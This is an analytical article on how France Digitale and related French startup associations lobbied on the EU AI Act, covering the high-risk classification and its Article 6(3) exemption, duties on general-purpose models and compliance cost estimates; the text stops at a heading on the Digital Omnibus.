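# France Digitale, Audrey Herblin-Stoop and French startup lobbying on the EU AI Act

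## Who spoke for French startups while the AI Act was negotiated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators for the EU's institutions reached a political deal in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. Its risk-based approach places heavier legal duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, and almost none on most uses. France Digitale, an association of French startups and the venture capital funds that back them, lobbied on the text from the proposal to the final version. It argued that lawmakers should regulate risky uses rather than the technology itself, and that compliance costs would be too high for small companies. Mistral, a Paris company that develops large language models, entered the debate only in 2023. Audrey Herblin-Stoop has run its public affairs since February 2024.

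No known source shows Audrey Herblin-Stoop working for France Digitale, and she joined Mistral about two months after the December 2023 deal on the AI Act, so her present job is not evidence that she took part in the earlier campaign.

### Audrey Herblin-Stoop

Herblin-Stoop has worked in public affairs since 2008, starting as deputy director of public affairs at MEDEF, the French employers' federation, according to the OECD biographical note *Audrey Herblin-Stoop*. In 2012 she moved to the communications agency TBWA\Corporate to lead its public affairs division. She headed public policy for France and Russia at Twitter from 2015 to 2022, and in January 2022 became director of public affairs and external communications at the betting group Betclic. She joined Mistral in February 2024. An OECD speaker page with the same title lists the same posts and dates, but gives no date for the move to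 Mistral. The wording is so similar that both pages are probably based on the same text.

Herblin-Stoop was therefore at Twitter when the Commission proposed the Act and at Betclic for most of the negotiations. No membership list has been found that shows whether Twitter, Betclic or Mistral belonged to France Digitale, nor have any public remarks by her about the Act from before 2024.

Mistral was founded late in the negotiations, two years after the AI Act was proposed and less than eight months before the deal. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that he and his co-founders had started the company on 28 April 2023, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was the company's public affairs adviser until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

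Herblin-Stoop's earliest traceable remarks on AI regulation come from a hearing at Paris city hall on 3 April 2024, three weeks after the European Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act. The Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) contains the minutes. Mistral then had about 43 employees. She told the councillors that she handled public affairs for the whole world alone, while Google, Meta and OpenAI had many people doing the same work. One councillor, Emmanuel Coblence, asked why a startup of forty with researchers on its staff had created such a post. She answered that AI was being regulated earlier than previous technologies had been, and that companies had long made the mistake of hiring for public affairs only once they had a problem. Lawmakers had settled the content of the Act by then, but a lobbyist who started in February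 2024 could still work on how authorities would apply it.

### France Digitale

France Digitale was founded in 2012. In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, it had more than 1,800 entrepreneurs and investors, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2021), the record of a hearing on digital sovereignty. Five years later its chief executive, Maya Noël, put the membership at more than 2,000 companies in sworn testimony to the inquiry that later heard Mensch (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026). The members are innovative companies and venture capital funds headquartered in France or elsewhere in Europe, and they work in almost every branch of the digital economy, from cloud hosting and software to health, robotics and AI.

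Noël said that France Digitale defends its members' interests before French and European authorities and helps them grow by introducing them to investment funds and to large companies that might become customers. Its members include both entrepreneurs and investors, and they elect six of each to the board, according to the association's *Who are we?*. When France Digitale complains about compliance costs, it therefore speaks for investors as well as entrepreneurs.

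France Digitale's members do not all have the same relationship to AI. In her evidence, Noël distinguished companies that produce technology, such as the cloud provider OVH, from companies that use existing technology to build a service, such as the medical booking platform Doctolib. She added that in the association's annual survey, more than 70% of members call themselves dependent on American products. Under the AI Act, a startup that builds a service on someone else's model would generally prefer the model's developer to carry the legal duties, while a developer such as Mistral has reason to want the opposite. What suited France Digitale's membership therefore did not necessarily suit Mistral, or vice versa.

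France Digitale supported some digital regulation. Nicolas Brien, who headed it at the time of the 2021 hearing, warned against building "digital Maginot lines" and asked for public purchasing and training to go with new rules. But he supported the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws on online platforms then in preparation, because they would rebalance dealings between small companies and the technology giants. The AI Act did not come up. At Noël's 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, Philippe Latombe, the deputy in the chair, complained that she wanted the rules to apply in one direction only. He said he had heard from her about a competition ruling against Doctolib, but not when the competition authority examined the cloud market and imposed no sanctions. Noël had already explained that she objected only to the Doctolib ruling's finding on "predatory acquisition".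 She answered Latombe that France Digitale had campaigned for both platform laws and wanted authorities to enforce them. His complaint is a little unfair to a body that exists to represent startups, but it is a useful warning for readers of its papers on AI.

Noël joined France Digitale in 2019 and became chief executive in September 2021, according to a speaker biography from the policy forum GLOBSEC. She led the association for all but the first months of the negotiation. She still held the post in August 2026, when CESE's *Maya Noël* (2026) listed her as France Digitale's representative on France's economic, social and environmental council. The association's AI Act papers name two other people, Agata Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau. Neither is on France Digitale's current team page, which lists other people in the European and regulatory posts.

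France Digitale, the consultancy Wavestone and the law firm Gide published a practical guide to complying with the Act. The association also drew on 40 startups and investors for a study of whether Europe can compete in generative AI. It has kept lobbying since the law was adopted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify and delay parts of the Act. In a March 2026 position paper, France Digitale judged the package "generally beneficial to startups and scaleups in Europe".

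Hub France IA, a second French association whose name is easily confused with France Digitale's, also lobbied on the AI Act. Its members are brought together by AI, while France Digitale's are startups and investors from every digital sector. It has had its own entry in the EU's register of lobbyists since April 2018. LobbyFacts' *Hub France IA* reproduces the entry, in which the association gives its aim as defending the general interest by spreading the understanding, mastery and good use of AI. Its lobbying operation was small by Brussels standards, with declared costs of €9,999 for 2019 and six people filling the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts.

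Hub France IA, an association with more than 150 members and partners, also signed different papers from France Digitale. Hub France IA (2023) set out the views of its working group on the Act and referred to a joint publication of December 2022 with AI associations from Germany, Austria, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands. France Digitale signed a joint statement in March 2023. One association's papers are not evidence of the other's views, even where both asked for lighter duties on small companies.

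### The law under negotiation

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It presented the uses as a pyramid with four levels.

The proposal banned uses in the highest tier, unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which a public authority rates people on their behaviour and then treats some of them worse for it. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, may be sold only if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems are those whose main danger is misleading people, and their requirements are lighter. For example, a company running a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk, and the Act adds no mandatory requirements for it.

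Most of the lobbying by startups concerned the high-risk level, because it carried the expensive duties. A system could be classified as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. It could also be high-risk if it served a purpose listed in an annex to the law, which covered areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and policing. Company size did not affect the classification, so two founders selling a tool that ranks job candidates were in the same category as a multinational selling one.

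Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. The employer who buys the ranking tool is a "user" in the 2021 text and a "deployer" in the final one, and has fewer obligations. A buyer can become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by changing it substantially. A startup that builds its ranking tool on another company's language model is still the provider of the tool, so it is responsible for a product whose main component it did not make and may not be able to inspect.

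Before selling the tool, the startup would have to set up a process for managing risks, examine the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs and design it so that a human can oversee it. It would also have to show that the system is adequately accurate and secure. The system would then go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. For most purposes on the list, including recruitment, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. Outside bodies do the check for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check.

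The legal requirements are broad. For example, they call for "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number that an engineer can test against. European standards bodies are supposed to fill the gap by writing detailed technical specifications, called harmonised standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. A provider may choose another route but must then justify its own solution, which is harder for a company without a legal department. The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before launch. Lawmakers later strengthened this part, and the final Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox.

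The Council, where member states' governments sit, and the directly elected Parliament must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Each first adopts its own version of the Commission's text. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to work out a common version, which both bodies must formally approve. The whole process took just over three years for the AI Act.

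| Date | Step | Herblin-Stoop's employer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | Twitter |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | Betclic |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position and the trilogues begin | Betclic |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach the political deal | Betclic |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the final text | Mistral |
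| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it | Mistral |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Mistral |

The Commission's 2021 proposal was built around a list of uses for AI systems, but a large language model has no definite purpose, since the same model can draft an advertisement or rank job applicants. The Council added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the detailed duties for later. The Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote obligations for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that others adapt to many tasks. The final Act has a chapter on these models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Their providers must supply technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, and providers of the most capable models have further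 safety duties. These obligations apply whatever a customer later does with the model.

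## The risk-based approach: regulating uses rather than technology

France Digitale argues that legal duties should depend on how AI is used, rather than on the sector or the technology. It reasons that AI causes harm through what people use it for, and that some uses are far more dangerous than others, even within one sector.

France Digitale does not seem to have published the argument in that form, and in its 2023 texts it assumes the first step without arguing for it. Others stated it outright. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, said in its *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023) that the association had supported rules "based on the uses of AI, not the technology itself". Several participants at a Paris conference in June 2023 made the same point. Agata Hidalgo, who handled European affairs for France Digitale, was on one of the panels, but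 the organisers' summary, Confrontations Europe and Renaissance Numérique's *Perspectives économiques et éthiques sur le futur de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), does not name the participants who made it.

The earliest detailed text available from France Digitale on the AI Act dates from March 2023, almost two years after the Commission's proposal. Seven national AI associations, including Hub France IA but not France Digitale, had sent the Commission comments in August 2021, in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Hidalgo later said France Digitale had worked on the Act for three years, so it presumably lobbied before 2023 without publishing a paper.

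### The two-criteria test

On 13 March 2023, a group of European startup and AI associations published a joint statement, reproduced in Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023). Tech Barcelona (2023), which represents the city's technology companies, wrote that it had signed alongside twenty other associations. The document listed only two contacts, Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau, France Digitale's AI regulation manager. France Digitale therefore probably coordinated the text, although all the signatories endorsed the wording.

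The associations wanted a system to count as high-risk only if a company deployed it in a high-risk sector and the use itself was high-risk. Their example was the justice system, where a search engine might help lawyers find court decisions and a virtual assistant might suggest to a judge how long a prison sentence should be. Both systems are used in a high-risk sector, but only the assistant is clearly a high-risk use. If it is wrong, someone may spend longer in prison, and a busy judge may not notice the error. A lawyer using a faulty search engine may waste time or miss a precedent, but still reads the decisions before relying on them.

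The test also works for software that handles CVs. Anything sold to recruiters meets the first condition, so the result depends on the task. A program that ranks applicants largely determines whose application a person will read, and a rejected candidate may never learn why, so this use is high-risk. A program that copies names, dates and diplomas from CVs into a standard form is used in the same sector but does not evaluate candidates, so the test would not classify it as high-risk.

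The associations neither defined a high-risk use nor said who would decide, which weakens their test. Their example compares two extremes, but most of the difficulty lies between them. A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents to the judge does more than search but less than propose a sentence, and the test does not establish whether its use is high-risk.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was also more precise than the associations' demand implied, because its annex listed particular purposes rather than whole sectors. In justice, for example, it covered systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, but not a search engine for lawyers. The associations' demand could therefore change the outcome mainly for systems that had a listed purpose but did only a minor part of the work.

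France Digitale and its allies issued a new statement on 20 June 2023, six days after the Parliament adopted its position. France Digitale introduced it on its website as *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe*, and Startup Poland (2023) published the full text and listed the 24 signatories. The signatories wrote that sectors alone should not determine which systems are high-risk, and they supported adding use cases to the criteria. They no longer demanded two cumulative conditions. Instead, they asked for duties in proportion to a company's size and resources, which is an argument more about cost than risk.

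### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The final Act kept the list of purposes and added a way out. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system with a listed purpose as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the style of a judgment without changing its content.
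- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026. A provider that meets one condition does not have to show separately that its system is harmless, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But it wants the conditions read narrowly, because the exemption removes protection from people. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone, or merely by requiring a human to approve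 the result.

Despite the exemption, a system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares current hiring decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies. The software might meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and the exemption does not apply.

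The CV ranker fails for the same reason, because it uses personal data to judge people's suitability for a job. It would probably fail even without the rule on profiling, since the Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not help either, as the lawyer Angene told employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026).

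| Tool | Two-criteria test of March 2023 | Final Act, as the Commission reads it in draft |
|---|---|---|
| Case-law search for lawyers | Not high-risk | Not high-risk: the purpose is not on the list |
| Keyword search of case law for judges | Probably not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Tool that selects precedents for a judge from the facts of a case | Unclear | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Assistant that suggests a prison sentence | High-risk | High-risk |
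| Program that copies CV details into a standard form | Not high-risk | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Program that ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk, because it profiles them |

The two approaches agree wherever the March test gives a clear answer. The Act has the advantage of also settling the intermediate case, based on whether the system influences the substance of a decision.

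In a round table in *IA Act* (2024), published by LJA Magazine, a French magazine for business lawyers, Hidalgo said that the Act respected the risk-based approach for systems with specific applications. She called the exemption "une belle victoire" (a fine victory) because, she said, all applications in education, law and recruitment had previously been classed as high-risk. Her description overstates what the 2021 text covered, but the exemption helps startups whose products do clerical work within a listed purpose, since it spares them most of the expensive duties.

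It is harder to say whether this was France Digitale's victory. Hidalgo said "we obtained" it, but in December 2022, three months before the joint statement, the Council had already adopted its own exemption for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. France Digitale may have argued for that exemption in private. The public record shows only that it asked for something similar and that lawmakers eventually adopted a version of it.

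### Providers as judges of their own risk

The strongest opposition came from 118 civil society organisations, including consumer and digital rights groups. They published a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, on 7 September 2023, during the trilogues (AlgorithmWatch, 2023; full text at Amnesty International). They blamed the exemption on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" and asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's original rule, under which a listed purpose was enough to make a system high-risk.

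They objected mainly that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They expected that national authorities would lack the staff to check these decisions and that countries would interpret the rule differently. They also argued, in a point relevant to startups, that an unscrupulous developer could declare its system harmless and avoid the cost of compliance while a more careful competitor paid it.

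The negotiators partly addressed this objection. The Parliament's version would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", which left providers plenty of room for interpretation. The final Act's four conditions and its rule on profiling leave much less. The provider must also document its assessment before selling the system, and an authority can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the law. But nobody has to approve the assessment in advance, and the final Act omits even the Parliament's requirement that providers notify an authority, which would have had three months to respond.

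The 2021 proposal already relied partly on providers' own judgment, because they state what their systems are for and usually carry out the conformity assessment themselves. But the provider of a high-risk system has to produce logs, test results and technical documentation that an inspector can examine, while the provider of an exempt system has to keep little more than its own explanation of why it is exempt.

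The Act requires providers that rely on the exemption to register their systems in an EU database, so that authorities at least know which claims to check. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, and France Digitale supported the removal in its 2026 paper. Lawmakers seem to have resisted. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the deal of May 2026 would require providers to register. France Digitale's position is hard to square with its own argument that duties should depend on the use, because authorities then need some way to find out when a provider has described the use wrongly, and registering a system takes little effort.

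There is little experience to settle the dispute. The duties for systems with a listed purpose will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amending regulation by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Models without a particular use

The argument from uses works much less well for general-purpose AI models, which have no single use for the law to rate.

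In March 2023 the associations asked lawmakers not to add provisions for every new application that attracted public attention, such as ChatGPT. They wrote that the Commission's proposal already contained obligations for generative AI and that policymakers should build on those. It is sensible not to write a law around one product, but the existing obligations were limited. They mainly required transparency for chatbots and artificially generated images, and did little to regulate the company that had trained the model. In a policy brief announced in the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, a group of AI researchers argued that the Commission's draft automatically left systems designed without a specific use out of the high-risk category, which in effect exempted their developers from several requirements.

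The June statement did not mention general-purpose models, although the Parliament had just voted for duties on their developers. Eight days earlier, one signatory, the international network of startup associations Allied for Startups, had warned in *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023) that heavy requirements could hurt startups that rely on such models. In October, the network's *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* (2023) went further. It argued that special rules for general-purpose systems contradict an approach that rates AI by purpose, since such systems by definition have no specific purpose. It added that 45% of startups in a December 2022 survey considered their own system general-purpose and would therefore face the new duties. That figure probably overstates the reach of the final rules, because a startup can sell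 a flexible product without having trained the model inside it.

France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on models with codes of conduct, but Agence Europe reported after the December 2023 talks that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. In the final Act, the strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are so capable that their failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

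The Act uses computing power to decide which models these are. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a typical text model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold itself.

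Hidalgo objected to this part of the law at the 2024 round table, and it was why she called France Digitale's overall verdict "mitigé" (mixed). She told LJA Magazine that lawmakers had abandoned the risk-based approach for these models in favour of substantial transparency duties and vague criteria for systemic risk. She said a threshold based on computing power would not last. She also worried that the Commission could add criteria later, leaving companies unable to know what the law would require of them.

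She was right that the threshold measures the technology rather than the use. Julia Apostle, a lawyer at Orrick who took part in the same discussion, also thought the Act had moved away from its original approach. The threshold is also likely to become a worse measure of risk over time. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. More companies will also exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional, because computing is getting cheaper.

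But her two complaints conflict, because a threshold that the Commission can revise stays up to date but gives companies less certainty than a fixed one. The French government dropped its reluctance about the deal after obtaining regular updates of the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*. A count of operations is best understood as a simple first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

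The basic argument for regulating models is that rules that apply only to uses place the whole legal burden on the company least able to fix problems in the model. A startup that builds a CV ranker on another company's model is legally responsible for the result, but it usually cannot see the data behind the model. If the model rates women's CVs lower, the startup can add filters or switch supplier, but only the developer can correct the cause. The Act therefore obliges model developers to tell the companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do.

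Some dangers also arise before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can help an amateur break into computer networks is dangerous once it is released or stolen, whatever its developer intended, and criminals will not declare a product for an authority to classify. A flaw in a widely used model can also appear in hundreds of products at once, even if each looks low-risk on its own. People do the harm by using the model, but the developer can test for such abilities before release and so can prevent the harm earlier than anyone further down the chain.

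The objection about cost remains. Allied for Startups' *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023) argued that duties on developers would make it harder for startups to create and use models. Mistral, which trains its own models, had also objected to such rules. Other small companies saw an advantage in them. DIGITAL SME's *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* welcomed the regulation of very large models because it would help small firms build on them, and considered small firms themselves excluded under the criteria. DIGITAL SME's position may have been better for the many France Digitale members that use technology made by others.

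## Compliance costs: what startups feared and what the figures show

The debate about compliance costs combined three claims: that complying with the AI Act costs money, that it costs small firms proportionally more, and that it will drive startups out of business or out of Europe. There is good reason to believe the first two, although published cost estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. There is little evidence so far that startups will close or leave.

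### Warnings about standards and certification

In December 2021, eight months after the Commission's proposal, France Digitale announced a partnership with AFNOR, the French standards body, and the General Secretariat for Investment, which manages public investment programmes for the prime minister. The French AI news site ActuIA reported it on 20 December. The partners wanted to explain the coming rules and standards to startups and give them a say in the standards. Noël told ActuIA, without giving a figure, that the new requirements would make some AI projects more expensive, and she warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies.

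At the 2024 round table in LJA Magazine, Hidalgo acknowledged that certification applied only to companies with high-risk systems, but called it very expensive for them. Many companies do not know how to obtain a CE mark, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Health companies are used to the process, she said, but startups selling legal or recruitment software often are not. Certification to an international ISO standard can require one or more full-time employees.

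She also objected that large companies write most of the standards. France Digitale has a permanent seat on AFNOR's AI commission, and Barreau has represented startups in a group within CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Hidalgo said that a colleague had spent two years on this work, which would be unthinkable for most small companies, and that Microsoft and Huawei were the best represented. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of standards under the Act, also lists unequal participation among its cross-sector findings. Apostle replied that the Act requires a transparent drafting process, and had noted earlier that some drafts were open to public comment. But commenting also takes staff time, so openness only partly solves the problem.

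### The €300,000 estimate

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* (2022), published the day before the Council adopted its position, said that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" to put one AI product on the market. A footnote cites page 153 of a study that the Commission had ordered for its impact assessment.

On that page, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for the first year. DIGITALEUROPE therefore took the top of the range and exaggerated it slightly. The range also applies only to a company without a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring products. The Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. CEN-CENELEC's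 draft European standard, *prEN 18286*, requires a company to identify the legal requirements, write a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities, set quality objectives and document all of it.

Renda and colleagues took the figures mainly from interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. To adapt them to smaller companies, they assumed that about half of most costs are fixed and that the rest grows with the number of staff:

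total cost = fixed costs + variable costs × employees / 100

At the low end, fixed costs are €167,100 and variable costs are €97,300, so a company with 50 employees pays 167,100 + 97,300 × 0.5 = €215,750. The same calculation at the high end gives about €318,500.

These totals include audits by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to check products. A 50-person startup that sells one CV ranker would pay less, because it does its own conformity assessment. The table applies the study's figures to that startup and to a company of the same size whose product needs an outside check. It adds the study's separate estimate of €29,277 a year for work on the product itself, such as checking training data, keeping records and testing accuracy.

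| First-year cost for a 50-person firm | CV ranker, checked by the provider | Product needing an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| New quality management system, with training and documentation | €63,000–123,000 | €63,000–123,000 |
| Information security system | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Documentation of the product | €7,500–22,500 | €7,500–22,500 |
| One employee to maintain the system | €62,400 | €62,400 |
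| Outside audits and reviews | none | €60,000–88,000 |
| **Subtotal** | **€156,000–231,000** | **€216,000–319,000** |
| Work on the product itself | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| **Total** | **€185,000–260,000** | **€245,000–348,000** |

The highest total would justify DIGITALEUROPE's wording, but it applies only to a product that needs an outside check and assumes costs at the top of every range. From the second year, the CV ranker would cost about €92,000 a year, mostly for the employee.

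A company that already has a quality management system would pay much less. Renda and colleagues estimate its first-year cost at €159,000 to €202,000, excluding work on the product itself. That includes the cost of the employee, although they write that such a company would have this expense anyway. Without the employee and the outside audits, the range is €37,000 to €52,000.

The Commission's impact assessment gave far lower figures, estimating that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The difference comes largely from the cost of a quality management system, which the Commission left out. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already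 had one. That assumption is reasonable for an established maker of medical devices but poor for a young recruitment software company, and Renda and colleagues themselves expected small firms to be less likely to have such a system. The Commission's figure is therefore probably much too low for many of the companies France Digitale represents.

The higher estimates are also uncertain. They rely heavily on one expert's experience of a different law, and they include an information security system that the Act does not explicitly require, though the study expects it to become good practice. On the other hand, they value staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at the study's workshop considered too low for AI specialists, and they leave out most legal fees and the income a company loses while it waits to enter the market.

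The study's formula also illustrates why small companies would pay proportionally more. In the first year, a company with no existing system would pay €17,700 to €25,200 per employee if it had 10 employees, and €2,600 to €4,000 if it had 100. The exact ratio follows from the assumption that half of most costs are fixed, so it proves nothing by itself. But the assumption is plausible, because every company has to read the same law and set up the same basic procedures. Herblin-Stoop later made the related argument that complex rules favour large firms.

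### What startups expected in 2022

A week after DIGITALEUROPE's statement, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, published a survey of startups together with Hub France IA and other national associations. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) does not list France Digitale as a partner. The 113 companies surveyed came from Austria, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands. They chose the risk category of their main product, rated the difficulty of each legal requirement, estimated their costs and said how they would respond. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate questionnaire.

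About a third of the startups surveyed expected their main product to be high-risk. The survey's headline range is 33% to 50%, presumably because the upper figure includes companies that were unsure. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%, but its figure covered AI systems in general. The survey covered the main products of startups that chose to answer, and companies worried about the law had more reason to take part.

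The startups also classified themselves, and only 65% had studied the Act beforehand. The questionnaire explained the categories, but the organisers acknowledged they did not know how well respondents understood them. A startup that wants a lighter law has no reason to choose the lower category when in doubt, and the organisers were lobbying for a narrower definition of high risk. The startups answered before lawmakers had settled the exemption for minor tasks.

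The Commission's estimate of the high-risk share may still be too low for startups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a later study funded by the Bavarian digital ministry, also found more high-risk startups than people commonly assume. In its summary for Germany, the institute added that the difficulties are concentrated in particular sectors and applications, so an average for all startups is not very informative.

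The 2022 survey is weaker evidence on cost. Sixty-three startups answered the question, and half gave amounts between €160,000 and €330,000. This is close to the range in the Commission's supporting study, so some respondents may have repeated a published figure. One French startup said it could not estimate the cost because it had four people and nobody in charge of quality. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) does not settle the cost either, since it covered nine companies and called its figures "indicative only".

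### Closures and departures

DIGITALEUROPE and other industry groups also warned that the Act could put AI startups out of business, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. Cost estimates alone cannot test this warning, because they do not show whether a company can raise its prices, find investors or switch to a less regulated product. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticised the Commission's supporting study for adding up compliance costs without estimating such market effects.

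Few startups in the 2022 survey said they were considering moving outside the EU or giving up AI. The summary puts the share at 16%, but the body of the text puts it at about 12%. The organisers may have divided by the number of companies in one place and the number of answers in the other, since 17 or 18 answers would be 15% or 16% of the 113 companies but about 12% of the 142 answers given. The summary does not mention that about 16% of answers predicted a positive effect on the business.

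The survey does contain some concrete cases. One investor reported moving a high-risk European startup to the United States because of the risk of such rules. A healthcare startup developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients was seriously considering switching from high-risk work to creative applications. But its largest known expense, €300,000 to €400,000 for certification, came from the existing law on medical devices. The AI Act would have added to that expense, but the company could not estimate by how much.

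Renda and colleagues expected a moderate effect on the survival of small firms if the law covered only high-risk systems. They thought the upfront cost might deter new companies from entering high-risk markets, while existing ones would still have reason to invest. Their comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is less reassuring than they suggest. Their estimate for an AI company with 100 employees and no quality management system is about eight times the €33,000 to €49,500 they cite for GDPR costs at a company of that size.

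Noël gave a different explanation for why French startups end up under American ownership when she testified to the Assemblée nationale in 2026. She said Europe lacked investors large enough to take over from the first venture capital funds, which want their money back within ten years. Companies also often sell when they are short of customers, and differences between national rules make it hard to grow across Europe. Compliance costs can make a shortage of capital worse, but a common European law could also reduce those differences. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can count the startups that closed because of them.

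### Sandboxes and relief for small firms

In their joint statement of March 2023, France Digitale and its allies asked for five features in regulatory sandboxes, according to the text published by Adigital. The final Act met some of these demands:

| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Permanent sandboxes instead of one for each project | At least one per member state, with a time limit for each participant |
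| Authorities with technical and market expertise | Authorities must have sufficient resources |
| Presumption of conformity after successful tests | No presumption, but authorities must take the results into account |
| Clear and harmonised conditions | The Commission sets common rules |
| Adaptation to startups and small companies | Priority access, generally free of charge |

The presumption of conformity would have been the most valuable of these, because a startup could have left the sandbox knowing its product met the requirements. It would also have been risky for the public, since a supervised test may not show how a system behaves with thousands of customers.

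In 2024, Hidalgo told LJA Magazine that sandboxes were wonderful on paper, but asked what they added when the law already had exceptions for research and development. No AI sandbox was really active at the time, although Spain was preparing one. France Digitale was discussing with the French finance ministry what legal and compliance help a sandbox could include. A startup in the 2022 survey had said that it needed paying customers, which it would not find in a sandbox.

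The Act gives small companies other help, including a simpler form for technical documentation, lower assessment fees and lower maximum fines. Some of this help predates the March 2023 statement. Hub France IA's *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* welcomed priority access to sandboxes, support with compliance costs and adapted penalties in the Council's version of December 2022. But the 2024 Act gave little relief on the most expensive item, the quality management system. It allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 employees, to use a simplified one. The 50-person startup could scale its system to its size but still had to cover every element.

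### The Digital Omnibus on AI

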